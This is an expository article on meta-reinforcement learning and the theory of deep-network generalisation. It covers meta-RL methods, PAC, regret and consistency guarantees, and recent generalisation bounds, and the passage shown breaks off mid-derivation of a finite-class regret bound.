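# Why meta-reinforcement learning rests on experiments: deep-network generalisation and the limits of theoretical guarantees

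## What meta-reinforcement learning is and what a guarantee about it would say

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns one task from rewards, by trial and error, and usually needs a great deal of experience. A meta-RL agent gets most of its experience before it meets the new task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef that has to work in kitchens it has never seen. Training it from scratch in each customer's kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous, so its maker trains it beforehand in many kitchens, until it has a procedure for learning its way around another one. This takes more training data overall, and the procedure is fitted to the training kitchens,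 so it may work less well elsewhere.

A guarantee about meta-RL would have to establish how much performance drops on new tasks. Most of the evidence comes from experiments. There are also theorems, but they concern several different questions, and telling them apart requires some definitions.

### Tasks, policies and the two loops

A task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The full specification consists of the possible states and actions, the transition probabilities (the dynamics), a distribution over initial states, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps in an episode. A policy maps states to probabilities over actions. The return of an episode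 $\tau$ is the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

and standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in a single MDP.

A reinforcement learning algorithm can be viewed as a function $f$ that takes data from past episodes and returns a policy. People normally design $f$ by hand. In meta-RL, a second learning process finds all or part of $f$ using tasks from a distribution $p(M)$. The tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in their rewards, dynamics or initial states.

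This gives two nested loops. The inner loop $f_\theta$ adapts to one task over a trial of $H$ episodes. The outer loop adjusts the meta-parameters $\theta$, which stay the same from task to task, so that the inner loop adapts better. In the formulation of Beck and colleagues, the outer loop maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\big[V_M(\theta)\big],\qquad V_M(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1}G(\tau_k)\,\Big|\,f_\theta,M\Big].$$

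Here $V_M(\theta)$ is the agent's expected return from a trial in task $M$, and $K$ is the number of episodes at the start of the trial whose rewards do not count. With $K=0$, the agent has to earn reward while it is still finding out which task it faces. A larger $K$ lets it explore in those first episodes without lowering its return, which can change the best strategy substantially.

### Three ways to build the inner loop

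Gradient adaptation keeps a conventional learning rule in the inner loop and learns a good starting point for it. In the best-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), $\theta$ is the set of initial weights of a policy network. The agent collects data $\mathcal{D}_0$ with those weights and takes a policy-gradient step,

$$\phi_1=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta\hat J(\mathcal{D}_0,\pi_\theta),$$

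where $\hat J$ estimates the return from the data and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The outer loop then moves $\theta$ in the direction that improves the policies with the updated weights $\phi_1$.

Memory methods have no such rule built in. RL², short for "fast RL via slow RL", feeds each state, action and reward into a recurrent network whose hidden state carries over from one episode to the next. At test time the weights stay fixed, and all adaptation happens in the hidden state. A transformer, a network that attends directly to earlier parts of its input, can replace the recurrent network. This kind of adaptation is now called *in-context reinforcement learning*, a term that *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on their history, without updating their parameters.

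Task-inference methods train a network only to identify the current task. VariBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL) trains a recurrent encoder to summarise the history as a probability distribution over a hidden vector, and a second network to predict rewards and next states from that vector. The policy receives the distribution's mean and variance along with the current state, so it can behave differently when the task is still uncertain.

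These designs trade speed of learning against the range of tasks they can learn. Beck and colleagues point out that a robot chef with a gradient-based inner loop may touch a hot stove several times before it has enough data for a useful update, whereas one with a memory may need to touch it only once. But if neither encountered a stove in training, the gradient-based chef could still learn to use one, given enough data, while the chef with a memory probably could not.

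### A goal hidden on a half circle

A small navigation problem illustrates the definitions. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) uses a version in which a point moves in the plane by at most 0.1 per step in each coordinate. The goal lies somewhere on a half circle of radius 1, and the agent cannot see it. Each step within 0.2 of the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. An episode lasts 60 steps, and a trial consists of two episodes with the same goal. A task is therefore a goal position on the half circle, and the task distribution is uniform over the half circle.

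An agent that knew where the goal was would go straight there, but one that does not know should travel along the arc until it receives its first reward, stay near the goal for the rest of the episode, and go directly to it in the second episode. The arc is about 3.14 long, so searching all of it takes at most 32 steps, which fit in one episode. This strategy is essentially the Bayes-optimal policy, the history-dependent policy with the highest expected return over the task distribution.

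"Bayes" refers to the agent's belief, its probability distribution over tasks given everything observed so far. At the start, the belief is uniform over the arc. Each unrewarded step on the arc rules out the goals within 0.2 of the agent, and the first reward rules out nearly all the others. A Bayes-optimal policy chooses actions based on both the state and this belief, so it gathers information when doing so is expected to add more reward later than it gives up now.

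Thompson sampling, a common alternative, is less efficient here. It picks one goal from those still possible and acts for the whole episode as if that guess were correct. One guess covers about an eighth of the arc, so most first episodes end without reaching the goal. Dorfman and colleagues trained their agent on stored logs of other agents, each of which had learned to reach one particular goal and so hadn't needed to search like this. They found that their agent still searched along the arc and clearly outperformed a Thompson-sampling method that could collect its own data.

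The half circle is unusual because its best policy is easy to describe. In most problems the belief is a distribution over high-dimensional dynamics and rewards, and planning over all the beliefs that might arise is intractable. *ContraBAR* (2023), which presents another method for learning near-Bayes-optimal behaviour, follows Dorfman and colleagues in judging the agent by whether it searches systematically and goes straight to the goal afterwards. That test is available for deterministic problems with a single sparse reward. On most other benchmarks the Bayes-optimal return is well defined but unknown.

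### Why the task is the unit of sampling

Suppose the outer loop has trained on $N$ tasks $M_1,\dots,M_N$. The generalisation gap is the difference between average performance on those tasks and expected performance on a new one:

$$\text{gap}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_{M_i}(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\big[V_M(\theta)\big].$$

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, observe that published work often presents performance measures only informally, in figures or captions, and rarely defines them mathematically. They also warn that returns from tasks with different reward functions may not be comparable even after rescaling, in which case an average over tasks has no clear meaning. The half-circle example avoids this problem because every goal gives the same reward.

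Theorems about the gap usually assume that the training tasks are independent draws from $p(M)$. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) makes this assumption, and the sample size in its results is the number of tasks. Time steps within a task share the same rewards and dynamics, so they are not independent samples of the task distribution, and an agent that takes a million steps on ten tasks still has a sample size of ten.

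A short calculation shows what this does to an estimate. Take an agent whose weights are already fixed, draw $N$ fresh tasks, and run $m$ independent trials on each. If $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of expected performance between tasks and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance between trials on the same task, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{Nm}.$$

More trials shrink only the right-hand term. With ten tasks, the left-hand term stays at a tenth of the between-task variance, however many trials there are.

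Training has the same limitation and adds a bias. If ten training goals fall at random on the half circle, the longest stretch without a goal covers on average about 27% of the arc. Further training on the same ten tasks adds no goals to that stretch, so the training score does not depend on how well the agent would perform there. The outer loop has also chosen $\theta$ because it does well on these ten tasks, so the training average tends to overestimate performance on new tasks. A sound evaluation therefore sets aside whole tasks for testing, rather than extra episodes of the training tasks.

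All of this concerns in-distribution tests, where new tasks come from the same $p(M)$ as the training tasks. If the test goals lay on the other half of the circle, the test would be out of distribution, and the gap defined above would not apply.

### Four kinds of guarantee

**How well will the agent do on new tasks, given that it trained on $N$ of them?** A PAC bound addresses this question. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct", and in meta-RL a typical statement is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training tasks,

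$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\big[V_M^{\mathrm{BO}}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\big[V_M(\theta)\big]\le\varepsilon(N,\delta),$$

where $V_M^{\mathrm{BO}}$ is the value of the Bayes-optimal policy in task $M$. The allowance $\delta$ is there for unlucky draws, such as ten goals that all land at one end of the arc. Rimon and colleagues prove bounds of this form, though they write them in terms of costs instead of rewards.

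Other PAC bounds limit only the generalisation gap, which is a weaker guarantee. An agent that stands still, out of reach of the arc, earns zero on every training task and every new one, so its gap is zero even though it never succeeds. A small gap implies good performance on new tasks only if the training score is also good.

**How much return does the agent lose because it has to learn?** A regret bound answers this. Regret is the shortfall in return against a reference policy, so a regret figure means little unless the reference is stated. The left-hand side of the inequality above is a regret measured against the Bayes-optimal policy, so the same theorem can be both a PAC bound and a regret bound. A stricter reference is an agent that already knows the task. Even a perfect searcher on the half circle has positive regret against this agent, because it uses steps to search. Beck and colleagues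 describe a result by Chen and co-authors that bounds the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy against the best policy for the particular task, for any task the distribution can produce. This limits the return lost by not knowing the task, but not how far a trained network falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy.

Convergence theorems give conditions under which repeated updates approach a solution of the optimisation problem, often only a local one, and some also give a rate. They can apply to either loop. MAML's inner loop inherits the guarantees of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, because it runs that algorithm from a learned starting point. Beck and colleagues call those guarantees rather weak, since a single step with estimated gradients can make the policy worse. Convergence on the training tasks also does not bound the gap between performance on those tasks and on new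 ones, because an outer loop may converge to a policy that suits ten training goals and no others.

A meta-reinforcement learning method is consistent if, given enough data, its agent could learn any task at all. This property doesn't depend on the training distribution, which makes it attractive for out-of-distribution tasks, but it sets no limit on how much data is enough. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) follow the usual convention and class MAML as consistent, because it continues to run gradient descent on the test task. They class RL² and VariBAD as inconsistent, because a network with fixed weights may be unable to represent an unfamiliar task, however long its history. They add that deep reinforcement learning algorithms are typically not consistent in the strict theoretical sense, so the label fits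 even MAML only loosely.

Xiong and colleagues then tested whether methods labelled consistent adapt well to unfamiliar tasks. Agents trained to reach goals on one quarter of a circle had to adapt to goals on another quarter. An agent scored 0 if it ended up no better than an untrained network and 1 if it matched training from scratch with the same budget. MAML averaged 0.80 when the reward depended on the distance to the goal, but 0.00 when reward came only near the goal, because it kept exploring in the direction it had learned in training and never received a signal to learn from. The study also included versions of RL² and VariBAD that updated all their weights by gradient descent on the test task, which makes them consistent by the same convention. These scored 0.42 and 0.29 on the sparse-reward problem. All three methods count as consistent, but their results were quite different, seemingly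 because of how they explored, and the definition of consistency assumes that exploration is adequate.

A guarantee of any of these kinds can be correct but useless. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than the worst possible value. On the half circle a trial has 120 steps, each worth 0 or 1, so without discounting the return lies between 0 and 120 and no agent can have a regret above 120. A theorem that limits the regret to 500 is therefore true of every agent, including one that stands still. A limit of 20 would be useful. Many bounds shrink towards zero as the number of training tasks grows, but the user of a particular agent has a particular $N$. If the bound first drops below 120 at a billion tasks, it is vacuous for an agent that trained on a hundred.

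## Whether theory explains why deep networks generalise

Meta-RL agents are deep networks, so a guarantee about new tasks has to account for how deep networks generalise. Most of the theory on this concerns supervised learning, usually image classification, where the problem is simpler. A network trains on $n$ labelled examples drawn independently from a distribution and is judged by its error on new examples from the same distribution. The meta-RL bounds of Rimon and colleagues have the same structure, with tasks in place of examples.

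### Counting the possible networks

The simplest bound treats training as a choice from a finite list $\mathcal{H}$ of possible networks. Let $L(h)$ be the expected error of network $h$ on new examples and $\hat L(h)$ its average error on the $n$ training examples, both between 0 and 1. If someone picks $h$ before seeing the data, the training examples are a fair test of it. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the training error is too optimistic by more than $\varepsilon$:

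$$\Pr\big[L(h)-\hat L(h)>\varepsilon\big]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

But training picks $h$ because it does well on these very examples, so the test is no longer fair. The union bound repairs this by covering every network on the list at once. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading training error is at most the sum of the separate chances, $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-class bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

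$$L(h)\le \hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

One image classifier has 1,649,402 weights and is trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. If each weight takes 32 bits, the list contains 2 to the power of 52.8 million networks, $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 36.6 million, and the square root is about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. It would still be vacuous if each weight took a single bit, because the square root would be 3.4. With 32-bit weights, the square root only drops below 1 at about 18 million training images. Yet a network of this size, trained on the 50,000 images, gets only about 14% of new images wrong.

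By the same formula, getting the square root down to 0.1 with 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$ requires a list small enough that about 180 bytes can completely describe any network on it. For a meta-RL agent trained on 100 tasks, the limit is only 68 bits, even allowing a gap of half the possible range of returns.

The bound is correct, but it holds for every network on the list, including the vast majority that training would never produce. Explaining generalisation therefore requires either a much shorter list or a better measure of complexity than the number of weights.

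### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran an experiment that eliminated many of the candidate measures. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10 twice with the same training algorithm settings, once with the correct labels and once with every label replaced by a random class.

The networks fitted the random labels almost as easily as the real ones. A small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% training accuracy on both. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on real labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network memorised 95.2% of the random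 labels. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images made of pure noise. When only some labels were random, they still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Random labels are also independent draws from a distribution, one in which the label has nothing to do with the image. The gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points for this distribution, so a bound that holds for every distribution must be at least that large here. If the bound depends only on the class of networks, the number of examples and the training algorithm, it is just as large for real labels, where the actual gap is 14 points.

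This argument rules out three classical explanations. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is the average correlation that the best network in the class achieves with random labels, and the experiment suggests that it is close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes, in the worst case over all datasets, so it cannot depend on whether the labels are real.

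Zhang and colleagues also tested explicit regularisation, techniques such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions. With all of it switched off, the ImageNet network still scored 59.8% on new images, compared with 77.84% with all of it on and 0.1% for random guessing. Weight decay did not stop Inception from memorising random labels on CIFAR-10, though it did stop AlexNet. Regularisation evidently helps, but it can't be the main reason these networks generalise.

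The experiment does not rule out measures that depend on the trained weights, since real and random labels lead to different weights. One candidate is the norm, or overall size, of the weights. For linear models, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues found that even for these models, the norm does not reliably track test error. Preprocessing MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, raised the norm of a linear model's solution from about 220 to 390 but halved its test error.

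### The dispute over uniform convergence

Later bounds replaced the parameter count with norms of the trained weights, but most kept the logic of the union bound. They use a technique called uniform convergence, which limits the largest difference between training error and true error across a set of networks, such as all those whose weight norms are no larger than the trained network's.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how such bounds change with the amount of data by training five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of increasing size. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while two prominent norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the weights moved further from their starting values as the training set grew. Rescaling the bounds by a constant factor would not correct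 this mismatch, since they rose while the error fell. The trend in the bounds improved when each update averaged over more examples.

They then built a linear classifier that generalises well although no uniform convergence bound can show it. Each input has a signal part $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector with squared length $1/n$. It also has a noise part $x_2$ in $D$ dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance $32/D$ in each dimension. One gradient step per training example, starting from zero, gives the weights

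$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_2^{(i)} .$$

The classifier is right when $y(w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2)$ is positive. The signal always contributes $+4$. On a training example, the noise contributes about $+32$, since $w_2$ contains that example's noise vector. On a new example, the noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 if $D$ is a thousand times $n$. The total is therefore nearly always positive on new examples, and the test error is tiny.

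Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the total to about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets the entire reversed dataset wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for all classifiers, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. Some classifier must therefore remain in the set together with a dataset on which its error is 1. Its true error is at most some small $\varepsilon$, so the bound cannot be below $1-\varepsilon$. This holds even if the set contains only classifiers that the algorithm actually produces.

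Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the entire new dataset, even though the dataset looked typical and the network had low error on random new points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training data. Their result concerns two-sided bounds and training without explicit regularisation, and they show that in their examples it extends to PAC-Bayes bounds.

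Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that the technique can still do part of the work. They compare the trained predictor $\hat h$ with a better-behaved surrogate $Q$ and split the expected gap into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\hat h)-\hat L(\hat h)]=\mathbb{E}[L(\hat h)-L(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[L(Q)-\hat L(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat L(Q)-\hat L(\hat h)].$$

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. In the paper's example of linear regression with more parameters than data, the surrogate is the solution the same algorithm would have found if the labels had contained no noise. Nobody has those noise-free labels in practice, so this method can prove a theorem about an algorithm but can't compute a numerical bound for one trained network.

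Another reply, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), requires the bound to hold only for predictors that fit the training data exactly. A classifier paired with its reversed dataset does not fit that dataset, so this restriction excludes the pairs that caused the problem. For linear regression with Gaussian data, the resulting bounds are strong enough to explain why fitting noisy data exactly can be harmless. The replies make uniform convergence work for linear models but not for the kind of network that concerned Nagarajan and Kolter, so the "may be unable" in their title still seems about right.

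*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general limit on estimates of the true error that use only the training set, the trained network and the class it came from. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, no such estimate can be accurate to better than about 1/8 for all algorithms and distributions, and any estimate fails for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. Intuitively, the data leave many labels undetermined, so the same training set and network can occur whether the network is right or wrong about the remaining labels.

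Their theorem allows a bound to be tight for a particular algorithm on natural images, but only if the bound relies on an assumption about the data or the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues complain that most published bounds do not state one.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The finite-class bound treats all networks on the list alike, but each network $h$ can instead be given a probability $P(h)$ before the data are seen, with higher values for networks that seem more plausible. Giving $h$ the share $\delta P(h)$ of the permitted failure probability, instead of an equal share, replaces $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ in the bound with $\ln(1/P(h))$. A network with a high prior probability then has a tight bound, however long the list is.

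*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) bases much of its case on this version. If $P$ favours networks with short descriptions, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly the size of the compressed network in bits, times $\ln 2$. One can therefore train a network by any method, compress it, and insert its training error and compressed file size in the formula. The number of weights no longer matters if they compress well.

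PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks. In the form that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give, for errors between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all distributions $Q$ at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L(h)]\le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat L(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

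$P$ is the prior, which must not depend on the $n$ examples. $Q$ is the posterior, which may depend on them in any way and in practice is often a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. The left side is the average true error of networks drawn from $Q$, and the first term on the right is their average training error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. The logarithm next to it accounts for the confidence level and is small, about 9 for 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. With the same $n$ and a divergence of 5,000, the square root is about 0.20.

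A broad $Q$ lowers the divergence because it does not specify each weight exactly. But networks drawn from it must still do well on the training data, so the bound is good only if the trained network still performs well when noise is added to its weights.

Choosing the prior takes most of the skill. The prior may depend on data that the bound does not use, so Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training set and centred the prior on the result. Training $Q$ further gave a divergence of only 1.62 and a bound of 14.04%, for a test error of 11.33%. Such a small divergence means that the posterior hardly moved from the prior, so computing the bound is close to an ordinary test of the first network on images it had not seen.

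### How researchers got below 100%

Dziugaite and Roy produced the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a modern network in 2017. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as about 17% on MNIST, for a test error of about 2.5%. The bound covers a network with random noise in its weights, not the network that ordinary training produces. In 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors lowered the bound for such noisy networks to about 2.3%, only 0.9 points above the networks' test error.

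Compression also yields bounds on a network's error. In 2019 Zhou and co-authors obtained a bound of about 46% on MNIST for a compressed network. In 2022 Lotfi and co-authors lowered it to 11.6% by training in a small subspace of the weights and rounding the result. For the 2022 work on CIFAR-10, Wilson reports a bound of 16.6%, while Göring and colleagues list about 58.2%. The lower figure probably uses a prior fitted to part of the training data.

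The compression bounds for language models adapt this approach. The method freezes a pretrained model's weights and adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can adjust only along a few directions. The resulting numbers are then rounded and encoded in as few bits as possible. Lotfi, Finzi and their co-authors dealt with two complications: the usual loss for text has no upper limit, and successive words are not independent examples. Wilson has since reported non-vacuous compression bounds of this general kind for models with billions of parameters.

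Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of the original network rather than a noisy or compressed version of it. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound, then measure how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled examples that neither has trained on. The original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. For a ResNet-18, a standard image network, this gave a bound of 17.36% on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 5.84%. A norm-based bound for the same network was about $10^{21}$ percent.

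The 17.36% bound came from the simplest surrogate, a network trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. With a compressed surrogate, the bound was 35.06%, and Bazinet and colleagues note that after pretraining the compressed part improved the surrogate only marginally, if at all. They also applied compression to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for classifying product reviews. The bound there was 0.152, which is only just non-vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 0.18. The actual test loss was 0.010.

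Göring and colleagues avoid measuring the weights altogether. They split the training set into five parts, hold one out and train a network on the other four. They then classify each held-out image by a vote among the training images whose representations in the network's last hidden layer are nearest to it. The error of the network trained on all the data is at most the sum of three rates:

- the error of the nearest-neighbour vote on held-out images,
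- the disagreement between the vote and the network trained on four parts,
- the disagreement between that network and the one trained on everything.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. The bound, including an allowance for sampling error, was 12.4%, and the test error was 4.3%.

| Work | Data | Test error | Bound | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | MNIST | about 2.5% | about 17% | Network with noisy weights |
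| Zhou and co-authors, 2019 | MNIST | about 1% | about 46% | Compressed network |
| Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, 2021 | MNIST | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | Network with noisy weights |
| Lotfi and co-authors, 2022 | MNIST | about 1% | 11.6% | Network trained in a subspace and rounded |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.84% | 17.36% | Original network; needs extra unlabelled images |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Original network; needs retraining on parts of the data and extra unlabelled images |
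| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 19.4% | 44.6% | As above |

These are real advances, but the tightest recent bounds for unmodified networks rely mostly on held-out data. Göring and colleagues acknowledge this and place their proof in the tradition of hold-out testing. A labelled test set gives an even tighter bound. A finished network is a class with one member, so the finite-class bound applies with $\ln|\mathcal{H}|=0$. For a network with 4.3% error on 10,000 test images, the true error is then at most 5.5% with 95% confidence. A bound that is looser than this and takes more work has to offer something else, such as saving labels or explaining why the error is low.

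### What would count as an explanation

Wilson thinks that existing theory already explains why deep networks generalise, and writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He shows that a polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. Zhang and colleagues found the same behaviour puzzling in networks. Wilson attributes it to a flexible class of models combined with a preference for simple solutions, which PAC-Bayes and compression bounds express mathematically. These bounds can also distinguish real labels from random ones, since Dziugaite and Roy's bound was non-vacuous for real MNIST labels and vacuous for random ones.

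This bound is a good answer to the charge that generalisation contradicts theory, because it shows that a network with low training error and a short description must generalise. But both properties are known only after training, and the bound does not explain why gradient descent on real data produces compressible networks. Wilson's partial answer is that weight settings that give simple solutions fill far more of the space than settings that overfit, so even random guessing can find them. He says it is still an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

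Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, try to tie the bound to what each layer has learned. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and with some simplification, their bound on the gap between test and training loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}},$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $r_{l-1}$ is the effective rank of the features entering it, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. In their experiments this complexity fell as networks grew, because the features collapsed onto fewer directions. However, the version that needs only the training data depends on a condition that nobody yet knows how to verify, which Li and Xu describe as a substantive open problem.

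Another objection is that many of these measures are fragile. Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis, who also co-wrote *Escaping Parameter Space*, argued this in a 2025 position paper. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In a network whose hidden units output either zero or their positive input, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes none of the predictions. Yet such rescaling can make the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large. Choosing the best rescaling typically halved the bounds in the paper's experiments and made some vacuous ones non-vacuous. So a large value may reflect only how the weights are scaled, which is a serious drawback for comparing two networks, though it doesn't make the bounds incorrect.

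Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, have a different kind of explanation in mind. They want a "learning mechanics" that predicts the course and outcome of training, much as physics predicts motion, and they value accurate predictions of average behaviour above rigorous worst-case bounds. They point to five kinds of progress:

- simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly,
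- limits such as infinite width,
- simple empirical laws, including the scaling laws that relate performance to the size of the model and the dataset,
- a better understanding of settings such as the learning rate,
- patterns that recur across very different networks.

Critics of the programme say it has mostly reproduced regularities that experimenters already knew. Its best-known practical product is a set of rules for transferring settings from small networks to large ones, and toy models or plain experiments can yield much the same rules. Simon and colleagues themselves list the prediction of scaling laws as an open problem and concede that theory plays little part in the everyday practice of deep learning. A young theory can fairly be expected to cover only a few phenomena at first, but this defence supports the prediction in the title's "will be" rather than a claim about what theory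 explains now.

These positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because "explain" has a different meaning in each. Wilson's evidence is about bounding the error. A bound of 12.4% can be correct and still predict poorly, because the error could be anywhere from 0 to 12.4%. Simon and colleagues want to predict the error itself, and their predictions may be too high or too low. They describe coarse averages, whereas the user of one trained agent needs to know about that agent. They also expect the theory to break down for many small or handcrafted systems, and many meta-RL test problems are both small and handcrafted, including the half circle with its hidden goal.

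A further demand on theory is to predict which networks will fail to generalise. This is closer to the original question of Zhang and colleagues, who asked what distinguishes networks that generalise from those that do not. The results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the bounds of Göring and colleagues ranked four architectures correctly. On CIFAR-100, a small vision transformer with a test error of 37.1% received a bound of 99.3%, while a plain feed-forward network with a test error of 75.2% received a bound of 100%. The bounds are nearly the same, although the second network makes about twice as many errors as the first.

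Göring and colleagues also added a penalty during training that pushed apart the representations of images from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy and the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour vote both collapsed towards chance. This suggests that the arrangement of classes in the last layers matters for generalisation. The vote is less useful for predicting failure, because scoring it requires held-out labelled images, which could be used to test the network directly.

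Some critics of learning mechanics think it lacks a theory of data. A network can only generalise to a new problem if the problem shares structure with its training data, and no current theory can measure that shared structure well enough to make precise predictions. Generalisation also depends on which solutions the learner tends to find, so a theory of data would not be enough. This gap matters especially for meta-RL, because the method depends on new tasks resembling the training tasks. The bounds in this section avoid the problem by assuming that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

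## Theorems on how many training tasks are needed and how far they may differ from the test

Counting arguments are harder to apply to tasks than to images. A classifier produces one label per image, but a meta-RL agent has to choose an action after every history it might see, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the trial. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) proved the first PAC bounds for this setting in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*.

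### The policy that does best on the training tasks

The sets of states $S$, actions $A$ and possible costs $C$ are finite. Costs replace rewards, and the agent tries to keep their sum low. The learner gets $N$ tasks drawn independently from the task distribution and a simulator for each, which it may use without limit, so only tasks are scarce. It then picks the history-dependent policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest average cost on the training tasks, and the theorem assumes that it finds the exact minimum.

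A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history. Each step adds a state, an action and a cost to the history, so there are roughly $(|S||A||C|)^T$ histories of $T$ steps, and the number of policies is about

$$|\Pi|\approx|A|^{(|S||A||C|)^T}.$$

This number is huge but finite, so the finite-class bound applies, with policies in place of networks. The estimation error counts twice, because the training tasks may flatter $\hat\pi$ and also make the Bayes-optimal policy look worse than it is. If no step costs more than $C_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret of $\hat\pi$ against the Bayes-optimal policy is at most

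$$C_{\max}T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

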